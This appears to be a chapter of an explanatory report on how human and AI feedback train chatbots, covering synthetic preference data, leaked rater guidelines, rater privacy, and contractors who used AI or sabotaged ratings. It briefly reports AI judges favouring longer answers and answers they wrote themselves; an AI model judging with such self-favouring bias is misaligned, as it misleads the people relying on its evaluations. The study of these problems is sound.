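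Banerjee and colleagues tested human and AI-generated comparisons at equal cost. They estimated that a human comparison cost $1.30, while a synthetic one, with an AI-generated conversation and an AI judgment, cost one or two cents. For helpfulness, $1,000 would buy 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones. They trained the three chatbots first on the preferred answers and then on the comparisons, using DPO. For 2,048 test prompts, an AI judge compared the trained chatbots' answers with reference answers.

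Synthetic data gave better results than human data at every budget where the researchers tried both. A few hundred dollars' worth produced most of the possible improvement, and adding more did little or made the chatbot worse. One chatbot's win rate for helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% when the budget reached $1,000. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three chatbots. It never caught up on summaries. Combining the two generally did no better than using the better one alone.

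This is strong evidence that a small team with $500 should start with synthetic data. It is weaker evidence that human judgments are worse than AI judgments, because the two datasets also contained different answers. The human data for summaries came from OpenAI's 2020 project, so the chatbots learned to imitate summaries from much older models. A fairer test of raters would have people and AI judge the same new answers.

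The choice of judge also matters. In *Boosting Reward Model with Preference-Conditional Multi-Aspect Synthetic Data Generation* (2024), reward models trained only on synthetic data generally did worse than those trained on human data, but the paper acknowledges that testing them against human ratings probably favoured human data. An AI judge may favour AI data for the same reason. Banerjee and colleagues did check their judge against two of the researchers on 50 comparisons of helpfulness. It agreed with one 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 80% of the time.

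*Skywork-Reward-V2* tested AI and human judgment as ways of selecting existing comparisons. Selection by AI alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while selection by people raised it by 2.3 points. Those AI judges are now well over a year old, so newer ones might do better, but the people also had the advantage of detailed rules and tools for checking answers.

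### Where people still add information

The textbook's rule of thumb is that human feedback has more random error and less bias than AI feedback. If so, buying more judgments helps much more with human feedback than with AI feedback. Even if a hundred AI judgments cost only a dollar, the extra ones don't correct a mistake that all of them contain.

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) describes three common biases in AI judges, which tend to prefer longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers they wrote. Asking the judge twice, with the answers in a different order, largely removes the position bias. The other two are harder to remove because the judge gives the same biased verdict both times. People have biases too, as the experiments on confidence and agreement show, so the rule holds only by comparison.

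A laboratory can use both people and AI as judges and save people for the comparisons where they help most. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes one such system, HyPER, which predicts how well a reward model would perform with different divisions of the work between people and AI. The tests covered reward models and the selection of finished answers, but did not show whether dividing the work this way produces a better chatbot after training.

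A simpler approach is to send people the questions on which AI judges disagree, but people often find these questions hard too. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts who classified texts agreed with one another 93% of the time when AI models mostly agreed, but only 60% when the models disagreed. One expert's verdict on a disputed text is therefore weak evidence. Since Wu found that errors on close pairs do the most damage, a laboratory might do better to buy three or four expert judgments on each hard comparison and let AI handle the easy ones.

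Experts can also give reasons for their verdicts. In the tenant's case, a housing lawyer can look up the local rule and write down which claim in the confident answer is false. The laboratory can then check that reason and use it to train an AI judge, as Wang and colleagues did. They expect human annotation to remain necessary for the foreseeable future, because even the best AI judges they tested missed more than half of the raters' reasons.

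## What leaked guidelines show about how raters steer chatbots

The experiments on raters' errors mostly used public datasets or people who took part in a single study. AI labs rarely publish the instructions they give raters for their current chatbots, so outsiders know these instructions mainly from leaks. The best-documented case is Project Lily, in which OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the replies. Cox revealed the project on September 14, 2026, after seeing its instruction guides, Slack channels and rating system, as well as some of the users' prompts.

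### How Project Lily works

A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and sees a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation around it. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several replies from ChatGPT.

Writing the summary makes it harder to rate the replies without reading the prompt. The summaries could also show why two raters disagree. In the tenant's case, one rater might write that the user wants to know whether the landlord may keep the deposit, and another that the user wants help getting it back. The second rater has more reason to prefer the answer that recommends asking for an itemised list. OpenAI had its raters do something similar in its 2020 work on summarisation.

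In Project Lily, one group of people writes the prompts and another rates the replies. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this separation reduces sycophancy.

Project Lily supplies only part of OpenAI's human feedback. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that the company had "thousands and thousands" of contractors and that several had been fired for using AI to do the work.

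The contractors earn more than $50 an hour, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on Cox's reporting and quotes one reviewer who found the job "very rote". DataAnnotation advertises a starting rate of $50 for licensed lawyers and doctors, and less than half that for generalists. OpenAI therefore seems to pay a professional's rate for work that may not require professional qualifications. It may want people it can trust with private conversations, or people who write unusually well, but neither article explains the rate. Nor is it clear from a single figure whether contractors with a better record earn more.

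### Rules on warmth, flattery and sounding human

According to one guide, an excellent reply shows an understanding of what the user wants, gives accurate help and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Reviewers also check for flattery, condescension, emojis and too much "AI-speak".

Other rules cover how ChatGPT talks about itself. Tech Times UK reports that it may say "I found some information", but not "I know what that's like" or "as a chef, I like to". So ChatGPT can use the first person to describe something it has just done, but not to claim experiences it hasn't had. Raters need no special knowledge to apply this rule, and two careful raters should nearly always agree on whether a reply breaks it.

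"Appropriately warm" is much harder to apply. Suppose ChatGPT tells the tenant, "That sounds stressful, and it's smart of you to check." One rater could find this kind and another flattering, and both could cite the guide. The reviewer quoted by Tech Times UK complained that the rules keep changing and often clash. The article gives no example, but the rules on warmth and flattery probably clash in some cases.

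When raters share a liking for flattery, collecting more ratings can't counteract it, but instructing them to mark flattery down can. This works only if the rater notices the flattery. "What a brilliant question!" is easy to spot, but a rater who shares the tenant's mistaken belief about nail holes will see nothing wrong with a sycophantic reply that agrees with it.

This weakness matters more because Project Lily's reviewers reportedly flag only obvious factual mistakes. Tech Times UK infers that other teams check accuracy. That is plausible, although the guide includes accurate help in its definition of an excellent reply. If no other team checked the same replies, a wrong answer in a pleasant tone could get a very high rating, especially if it sounded confident.

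### From a rule to a reply

A rule in a guide can change a chatbot by changing which replies raters prefer. Suppose ChatGPT writes two replies to the tenant that are identical except that one begins with "I know what that's like." Without the rule, 60% of raters prefer the reply with that sentence because it sounds friendlier, but only 15% of raters who apply the rule prefer it.

If the starting model uses the sentence half the time and the drift penalty is 0.2, the formulas for RLHF give these results for a chatbot trained to the optimum:

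| Raters who apply the rule | Share preferring the reply with the sentence | How often the trained chatbot uses it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 88% |
| Half | 37.5% | 7% |
| All | 15% | 0.02% |

The rule reverses the chatbot's habit even when half the raters ignore it. Rater consistency still makes a big difference, from one reply in 14 (7%) to about one in 6,000 (0.02%). A guide that changes often would probably give results closer to the middle row, because some raters would still be using an older version.

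These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones. The evidence for each step in Project Lily is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A guide contains the rule | Direct: Cox saw the guides |
| Raters mark down replies that break it | Partial: Cox saw the rating system, but no figures are public |
| OpenAI trains ChatGPT on the ratings | Partial: Cox reports this purpose but not the training method |
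| ChatGPT breaks the rule less often | Inferred: nobody has published a comparison of ChatGPT before and after |

OpenAI might train a reward model on the scores, train ChatGPT to imitate the best replies, or use the critiques to write rubrics for an AI judge. It might also use some ratings only to compare versions of ChatGPT. Even those ratings can steer a chatbot's behavior if the company releases the version its raters like best.

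Leaked guides are therefore good evidence of what a company wanted at a particular time, and weaker evidence of what its chatbot learned. What leaks also depends on who was willing to talk. Someone on a project about tone can reveal the rules on tone, but the public might never hear about a team of doctors checking medical answers for the same company. Cox did not publish any of the users' prompts, to protect sources, so outsiders can't rate the same replies and measure how often they agree with the contractors.

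### Raters for Claude, Gemini and Grok

Anthropic confirmed to Cox that people review conversations with its chatbot, Claude, but the confirmation didn't cover the reviewers' instructions. In its 2022 paper, Anthropic said it let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. Anthropic may well have stricter rules now, so the paper is a poor guide to its current practice.

Google uses outside workers on a larger scale. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) compares OpenAI's contractors with the thousands of quality raters who help Google test its search and AI results. Many of the people who rate Gemini, Google's chatbot, have worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic's generalist raters started at $16 an hour and its more specialised "super raters" at $21, less than half of what Project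 Lily's contractors reportedly earn.

A change in Google's rules is the clearest documented case of a company asking raters to judge topics they don't understand. GlobalLogic's raters could once skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge it, for example in coding or mathematics. In December 2024 TechCrunch reported that Google had told them to stop skipping such prompts and instead rate the parts they understood, adding a note that they lacked the knowledge to judge the rest. They could still skip prompts that were missing text or had harmful content requiring a special consent form.

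The new rule is less reckless than it sounds if Google uses the notes, because a rater who knows no cardiology can still judge whether a reply about heart medicine is readable and answers the question. But if the score is separated from the note, a layperson's 5 out of 5 for clear writing could be treated in training as a 5 for the medical answer. It is unclear from TechCrunch's report what happened to the notes. Google has said that its raters' scores are one of many measures of its systems and do not directly affect its models, though indirect effects would still matter, as with OpenAI.

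GlobalLogic employed the raters, but Google decided what they could refuse to judge. The published accounts of Project Lily don't identify who wrote the guides or explain what a contractor should do with a technical question. Contractors choose their own tasks, which may help them avoid unfamiliar subjects, but they see the full prompt only after choosing.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, calls its raters tutors and has hired many of them directly. In February 2025 Business Insider reported on training documents in which xAI told tutors working on its chatbot, Grok, to watch for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". Some tutors thought the company was steering Grok towards right-wing opinions. These rules differ from a ban on emojis because people disagree along political lines about what counts as a violation. High agreement among xAI's tutors could simply mean that they had learned the company's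 view. In Coyne's terms, the tutors were extending the designers' judgment, and their ratings would be poor evidence of what the public thinks.

xAI later changed its mind about which raters it needed. In September 2025 it dismissed about 500 tutors, mostly generalists, and announced that it would expand its team of specialists tenfold. Google had asked generalists to cover more subjects, while xAI decided to pay more people who already knew them. Neither company has published results that would show which approach produced better ratings.

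### What raters can see about users

Raters on Project Lily do not see ChatGPT usernames, but above the prompt they sometimes see a "user memories summary", which describes what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they may live. OpenAI probably includes it because ChatGPT can use the same memories in its replies. Without the summary, a rater would not know why a reply mentioned a user's newborn baby, for example. But these details could also let a rater recognise the user.

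Cox reports that OpenAI first runs conversations through a version of Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal details. The publicly released version looks for eight kinds of information: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It distinguishes private details from public ones, so it is supposed to mask a user's name but leave a president's.

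On a corrected version of a standard test, the filter found 98.08% of the personal details, missing about one in 52. At that rate, if a conversation contains ten details and the misses are independent, the filter has an 18% chance of leaving at least one visible. Real conversations may be harder than the test. On one specialised kind of text, the filter's overall score was 54% before OpenAI gave it some extra training and 96% afterwards. OpenAI uses its own adapted version internally and has not published that version's results on ChatGPT conversations.

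Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave a lot of personal information in the text. A tenant might write that she is the only vet in a small town and that the dispute has made her depression worse. None of the eight categories covers her job or her illness, and the two facts together could identify her to a neighbour. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool" and says it can miss unusual identifiers and remove too much or too little from short texts.

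Removing too much information can make the ratings less reliable. In OpenAI's example, the filter masks a product's launch date in a business email. If it masked the tenant's move-out date, a rater could not check whether ChatGPT had correctly calculated the deadline for returning the deposit.

Project Lily's guide tells contractors to escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise possible safety concerns, though by then they have already read the conversation. These escalations are separate from the reviews OpenAI carries out when it detects that a user is planning to hurt someone.

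Meta's contractors see personal details too. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it deliberately limits the personal information contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may access some of it under the company's privacy policies. Raters need some of this information to judge whether a reply suits a particular person.

### What users are told and can switch off

Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Project Lily* that nobody hacked OpenAI to read the conversations and no access control failed, since human rating is a normal part of training chatbots. In Cornelißen's view, the size of the programme and its use of real conversations were new.

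Users may still not have expected people to read their prompts. Some of the prompts Cox saw asked ChatGPT to keep the contents to itself, and a person who works with the prompts doubted that users would imagine a contractor reading them. Cox asked OpenAI where it told users about human readers. The company did not answer before the article appeared and pointed to a help page afterwards, according to Constantin (2026) in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

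OpenAI discloses that people may read users' conversations, but users have to find the right page. *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that OpenAI trains on conversations unless users opt out, but does not mention people reading them. On a separate page about data in its consumer services, OpenAI says that authorised staff and outside service providers may read conversations to improve its models, unless the user has opted out. It adds that it logs all such access, and asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed.

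The two pages together describe these choices:

| What the user does | What OpenAI says it does |
|---|---|
| Leaves the settings alone | May train on conversations and let authorised people read them |
| Opts out of training | Stops using new conversations for training |
| Opts out, then clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | May train on the whole conversation |
| Uses a temporary chat | Does not train on it, but may keep a copy for 30 days for safety |
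| Deletes a chat | Deletes it within 30 days, with exceptions |
| Uses a business account | Does not train on the content by default |

People who have opted out of training can easily undo that choice by accident when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. Someone who clicks thumbs-down because ChatGPT got a medical question wrong may be handing over the entire conversation, including the symptoms they described. OpenAI's explanation covers training on that conversation, but it is unclear whether contractors may also read it.

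Deleting a chat might also not remove the copy that a rater sees. OpenAI makes an exception to deletion for chats that it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the user's account, and conversations in Project Lily could fall under this exception.

Constantin reports that Anthropic uses human review for chats from users who have turned on the relevant setting, and removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. A short notice like this is easy to add and reaches people who would never open a help page.

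European law may require more from OpenAI than a page that users have to look for. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that an organisation collecting people's data must tell them at the time who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify anyone from it. Constantin concludes that OpenAI therefore had to tell users about its contractors. That follows from the ruling, but the court did not consider ChatGPT or decide whether a help page like OpenAI's would be enough.

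Two ChatGPT users have also sued OpenAI in a proposed class action. They accuse it of misleading them about their privacy and letting "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. All of this, including the figure of millions, is alleged. Cox's documents support the claim that outside contractors read real conversations, but OpenAI can cite its help page and the opt-out in its defence.

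### Other people's secrets

Raters can also expose the secrets of people who have never used the chatbot. OpenAI has asked contractors to upload real work from earlier jobs, such as Word documents, spreadsheets and presentations, according to *OpenAI is reportedly asking contractors to upload real work from past jobs*. Contractors are supposed to remove confidential and personal details first, using a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing".

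Real files are valuable because they contain the awkward details of actual work, which invented examples often lack. But the contractor has to decide what a former employer would consider confidential without being able to ask. A spreadsheet with no client names can still reveal how a firm sets its prices. The lawyer Evan Brown told Wired that any laboratory taking this approach puts a lot of trust in its contractors.

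Platforms have also exposed information about the raters. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. The files included confidential instructions, the private email addresses of thousands of contractors, and notes on which of them Scale suspected of cheating. Scale said it would investigate, and it disabled public sharing of documents from its systems.

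Such an exposure can also affect the ratings. Anyone who reads a project's instructions in advance can prepare for its qualification test, and anyone who can edit the instructions could change what hundreds of raters reward. Business Insider did not report that anyone had tampered with them.

In March 2026, Mercor confirmed a more serious kind of incident, saying it was one of thousands of companies affected when attackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have obtained Mercor's data. Mercor would not tell TechCrunch whether the attackers had taken customer or contractor information. A few days later, Wired reported that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. Mercor asks raters for recorded interviews, identity documents and selfie videos, so a theft from its systems could reveal far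 more about them than the email addresses in Scale's files.

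## When raters use AI or stop trying

Tests, guidelines and higher pay improve feedback only if the people who qualified make the judgments themselves and keep trying. On September 22, 2026, Cox reported on the news site 404 Media that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors working on OpenAI projects. According to one document, those projects can include more than 10,000 people. One contractor called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP" and said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. It's clear that raters use AI and lose work over it, but nobody gave Cox a count of how many do.

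One dismissed contractor admitted to using AI, saying "I just needed a little boost," and described finding no joy in the work. The termination letter cited problems with the "authenticity" of the contractor's work.

Reviewers on these projects look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and tasks finished very quickly. Their instructions forbid GPTZero and all other AI detectors as unreliable. Reviewers can't use AI themselves either, even Grammarly or automatic translation. They must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue, and must not explain their suspicions to the rater, who could use the explanation to hide better next time.

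Judging the overall pattern is sensible, since many honest people use dashes. But several clues are stronger evidence than one only if they have separate causes. A fluent writer who knows the subject may finish quickly and write polished prose, and a reviewer could easily count these as two signs of AI. Keeping the reasons secret makes such mistakes hard to correct, because an honest rater can't answer an accusation without knowing the evidence for it.

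Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which told Cox that its contracts "strictly prohibit the use of LLMs to complete projects" (LLMs are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT). Mercor said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done this. Its general guidance lets raters use ChatGPT to fix grammar and lightly adjust phrasing if the ideas and structure are their own, but forbids them to use it to judge answers. The two policies are consistent if "complete projects" means doing the substance of the work. But a reviewer who had read only the general guidance could still break the stricter project rule by tidying a comment with Grammarly.

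A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, described giving up on the task and either choosing answers at random or picking the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference when hundreds of other people were rating too. The doubt is reasonable, since Wu found that the reward signal halved only after at least 16% of the labels were wrong, and one rater among hundreds would contribute a far smaller share.

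Exhaustion can also make ratings careless. An article by 科技迷M (2026) on the Chinese news site ifeng, *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows a Mercor contractor under the pseudonym Katya. Her first project stopped after two days. When Mercor offered her another, rating chatbot conversations, she started on a Sunday evening and worked until she had to sleep. Someone who fears that the work will vanish has a good reason to keep rating long after they can no longer concentrate.

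### Spam on Scale AI projects

*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, by Landymore, summarises a 2025 Inc. magazine report on a more serious breakdown at Scale AI. The company's "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to have specialists train Google's AI. According to internal documents, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes" between March 2023 and April 2024.

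A former manager told Inc. that nobody checked whether contributors held the degrees customers required, and that there were too few people to track down spammers. Scale once moved 800 spammers onto the manager's team. Former contractors said many spammers got paid anyway, and that some who were caught by Scale came back by using a VPN, which hides a person's location.

Scale advised supervisors to check work with an AI detector called ZeroGPT. Memos also called for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Blocking a whole country shuts out its honest raters, and spammers can get around the block with a VPN.

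A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Scale could have paid for a lot of spam and still removed most of it before delivery. The reporting is good evidence that initial screening failed, but it doesn't establish how much spam reached Google's models.

### How many people use AI for online work

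The best-known early estimate comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words. GPTZero, a general detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had produced with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector on ChatGPT's summaries and on ones that people had written for an earlier study.

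The detector was right 99% of the time in tests, and 97% of the time on abstracts it had not seen in training. It rated 21 of the workers' 46 summaries as more likely than not to be AI-written, and 15 as at least 98% likely, which is where the widely quoted range of 33% to 46% comes from. With so few summaries, the margin of error runs from 20% to 61%.

The 99% figure applies to text that the researchers generated, and a worker who edits ChatGPT's answer or uses a different model may be harder to catch. But keystroke records supported the result. Workers had pasted text into all 15 of the most suspicious summaries, and the detector classed as human all five summaries that workers had typed entirely themselves.

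A month later, a larger team repeated the task on Prolific. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that about a third of 168 people had used AI. In a second experiment with 720 people, the estimate fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers asked participants not to use AI and showed the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy the text. Strict checks, such as looking for impossibly fast work, identified 31 people who had used AI, but only 11 of them admitted it when asked.

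For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a short survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, using people with approval rates above 98%. They flagged anyone who both copied text from the survey and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something into every written answer, or admitted to using AI. One person pasted the words "Ask ChatGPT" along with an answer, then deleted those words.

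| Platform and date | Task | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, June 2023 | 46 summaries | 33% to 46% |
| Prolific, July 2023 | 168 summaries | 33% to 35% |
| Prolific, July–August 2025 | 50 short surveys | 8% |
| Mechanical Turk, July–August 2025 | 49 short surveys | 84% |

About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants in 2025 had closely related internet addresses, so a few organised groups may account for much of the AI use there. The 8% on Prolific was only four people, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%. Xu and Malkin flagged nobody in a separate group of 50 they had asked not to use AI.

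These figures don't show that AI use on Prolific fell after 2023. Summarising a medical paper is tedious work that ChatGPT does well, while surveys collect people's own opinions. Xu and Malkin also couldn't confirm who had used AI, and their checks would miss anyone who retyped an answer.

The figures also don't apply directly to professional raters. OpenAI's contractors have more to lose than someone taking a $1.25 survey, but they spend far longer on repetitive writing. Some people who know the risks use AI too. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers about the problem, and nine said they had used AI to fill in part of the survey. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI use.

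### Labelling with AI suggestions in view

A rater may ask ChatGPT for its opinion only as a check. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how AI suggestions affect people's own labels. They asked 410 Prolific workers to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Most worked on discussions of Covid vaccines in New York, with 20 themes to choose from, and each excerpt was labelled by five people. Some workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4, while others saw no suggestions.

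| New York excerpts | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |
| Average time per label question | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |

The suggestions changed what the excerpts appeared to show. Workers identified four of the 200 excerpts as describing people who based their vaccine decisions on data when they had no suggestions, and 19 when they had suggestions in plain text.

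The workers did not save time, though they may have spent part of the extra time answering a question about whether the suggestions helped. They felt more confident and did equally well on questions that tested their basic understanding. A platform that looked at agreement, confidence and attention checks would have concluded that the work had improved or stayed the same.

The labelling may have improved in some ways, because GPT-4 could have pointed out themes that tired readers missed. But the labels could no longer be used to test GPT-4 independently. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match, when Schroeder and colleagues marked it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A laboratory could make the same mistake if it measured a chatbot using ratings from people who had consulted that chatbot.

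### Why the damage depends on the task

When a rater copies an AI's choice between two answers, the laboratory learns what the AI prefers, which it could have found out for about a cent. The copied choice can also distort the result. Suppose 60% of careful raters prefer the cautious answer about nail holes, but the AI that some raters consult always prefers the confident one. The share of recorded votes for the cautious answer then depends on what the other raters do:

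| Raters not doing the task properly | They copy the AI | They choose at random | They reverse their honest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% | 59% | 58% |
| 30% | 42% | 57% | 54% |
| 50% | 30% | 55% | 50% |

If 30% of raters copy the AI, the majority switches to the confident answer, whereas the same number of saboteurs would leave the cautious answer ahead. Copying does more harm in this example because the AI always makes the same choice, while saboteurs reverse their own opinions, which vary. If the AI preferred the cautious answer, copying would raise that answer's share from 60% to 72% and make the public look less divided than it is.

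A chatbot trained to imitate demonstrations copied from another model picks up that model's habits as well as its opinions. The copied text may be quite good. In the 2023 Prolific study, summaries that the detector classed as AI-written kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the others, but they were also much more alike. Over thousands of copied demonstrations, a chatbot could lose some of the variety that the laboratory was paying people to provide and learn the other model's factual mistakes.

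Rubrics may be the riskiest thing for raters to copy from a chatbot. On Katya's first project, raters spent several hours per task writing a prompt, an ideal answer and a rubric, which was a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. If one chatbot wrote both the answer and the rubric, the criteria would favour that chatbot's way of answering. They could also omit a point that only a specialist would think of, and every answer the laboratory later scored with that rubric would have the same gap.

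### Do copied answers cause model collapse?

Cox connects the dismissals to "model collapse", in which models trained on AI-generated text become worse and worse. If 1% of human answers use an unusual but helpful approach, and a model learns to use it equally often, a sample of 100 of the model's answers has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. A new model trained only on a sample with no examples couldn't learn the approach, and neither could later models trained on its answers.

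Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this kind of decline in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a series of small language models, each on text generated by the one before, and the text got worse. When they kept 10% of the original human text in every round, the decline was much smaller. The same year, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that errors kept growing when they replaced the earlier data with AI text, but stayed within a limit when they kept the earlier data and added AI text to it.

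OpenAI's situation differs from a closed loop. Some of its contractors copied AI answers, but others presumably did the work themselves, and the company still has the human writing it used in earlier training. A comparison copied from an AI also adds no text for the chatbot to imitate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) is right that Cox's reporting does not prove collapse in OpenAI's systems.

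Laboratories also train on AI-generated answers deliberately, often with good results. When Llama 2 got worse at rhyming, Meta could bring back good answers from earlier versions because it knew where each answer came from. When workers secretly copy AI answers, the problem is harder to manage because the laboratory believes people wrote them and may use them to try to correct habits that the answers themselves contain.

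### What the defences can catch

Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI use, 28 cited unusually fast work as a clue. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for other people. The difference could be due to chance, and nearly all the suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so it may reflect the platform instead. Even so, it doesn't support the idea that AI users work faster. Raters can also get into trouble for working slowly. According to Briefly's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding*, Handshake gave a suspended contractor a list of possible violations that included taking three to four times as long as expected.

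Prolific looks for more than 15 kinds of behaviour, such as pasting text and switching tabs. Its check for chatbot use works only on written answers, according to its help page, so it can't catch someone who asks ChatGPT which answer is better and then clicks that one. A separate check covers clicked answers, but it looks for software operating the page without a person.

Blocking copy and paste can backfire. When Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk, AI use appeared to fall, but 29% of participants gave irrelevant answers or replied "yes" or "no" to questions that needed more. Another 14% left no keystroke records, possibly because they had disabled the tracking.

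A video interview makes it harder for someone to get hired under a false name, but shows little about how they will work weeks later. Mercor's periodic screenshots could reveal a chatbot in another window, though not one on the rater's phone. The screenshots also create a privacy risk. Contractors have sued Mercor over a data breach that allegedly exposed screenshots of their computers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

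**Gold questions** are poor at catching people who copy an AI, because a leading model will probably answer any clear-cut question correctly. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all passed the reading question in Xu and Malkin's survey. A platform would need questions that specialists answer correctly but popular chatbots get wrong, and would have to replace them whenever the chatbots improved.

**Reviewers.** On one Handshake project for OpenAI, contractors' work went through two reviews at Handshake, including one by an industry expert, and a third at OpenAI, according to a Business Insider article republished by Business News Orange County (2026). An expert has a good chance of noticing when a copied rubric misses something important, but spotting AI from the writing alone is harder. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the copying checks flagged 11 people whose answers two researchers judged genuine, and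 did not flag six people whom the researchers suspected.

**Comparing raters with an AI.** Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a method for tasks that raters answer by clicking, in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. It builds on Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, which rewards raters when their answers match on the same question and penalises them when their answers match on different ones. The platform also has a popular AI answer the questions, and compares raters' answers only across questions to which the AI gave the same answer.

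Suppose the AI chose A on all 100 pairs of answers. Two raters who copied it would score zero, because the reward and the penalty would cancel out. If two honest raters instead each chose A on 70 pairs and B on 30, and agreed on 80 of them, their choices on unrelated pairs would match 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Each would score 0.22 (0.80 − 0.58).

In simulations, this method was the most reliable of those tested on a mix of honest and cheating raters. It can catch people who copy an AI or guess on some of their questions, but it is less reliable against someone who thinks about each question and then adjusts the answer to fit the AI's. It needs several raters per question, and laboratories often buy only one judgment for each. A careful person who happens to agree with the AI every time would also score zero.

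### False accusations and lost income

When few people cheat, even an accurate check can be wrong about many of the people it flags. In Prolific's tests, 98.7% of the people its chatbot check flagged had used AI, and it wrongly flagged 0.6% of those who hadn't. Both figures can be true only if at least about 30% of the test group used AI. If only 8% of participants used it, about one flag in 15 would be wrong, even if the check caught every user. If only 2% did, nearly one in four would be wrong.

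Long-term raters face such checks repeatedly. If a check wrongly flagged 0.6% of honest tasks at random, someone who completed 100 tasks would have a 45% chance of at least one false flag. In practice, false flags probably affect some raters more than others, such as those who draft their answers in another program and paste them in.

Judging raters by their writing style is also unfair to some of them. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven AI detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors labeled more than half of the essays AI-written on average. Scale was using ZeroGPT in that period on a workforce with many non-native speakers, so some of the "spam" it found may have been honest work. Newer detectors may do much better.

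Customers often punish workers on evidence this weak. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. Besides speed, the most common clues were an AI-like style and answers that seemed too fluent or generic. Only nine of the researchers had workers who volunteered that they had used AI.

A platform can discard suspicious work without accusing anyone. This costs little when the work is a single comparison that another rater can redo for about a dollar. Discarding everything from raters who seem careless is riskier, because their answers may differ from other people's in a consistent direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful.

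Removing a rater should require much stronger evidence. Someone earning $50 an hour for 20 hours a week loses $1,000 for every week of a mistaken suspension. For less than that, a platform could pay the rater to do a few new tasks on a video call and explain each choice, then compare the results with the disputed work. This would give an honest rater a way to clear their name, and the reviewer wouldn't have to reveal which clues had raised the suspicion.

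## What workers and court cases say about pay, rejection and lost access

A mistaken suspension takes away a rater's income from a platform all at once. Raters also lose money in smaller ways, by taking unpaid tests, waiting for tasks and doing work that a reviewer then rejects. Platforms rarely publish what people earn after these losses, so most of the evidence comes from workers, through surveys, interviews and lawsuits.

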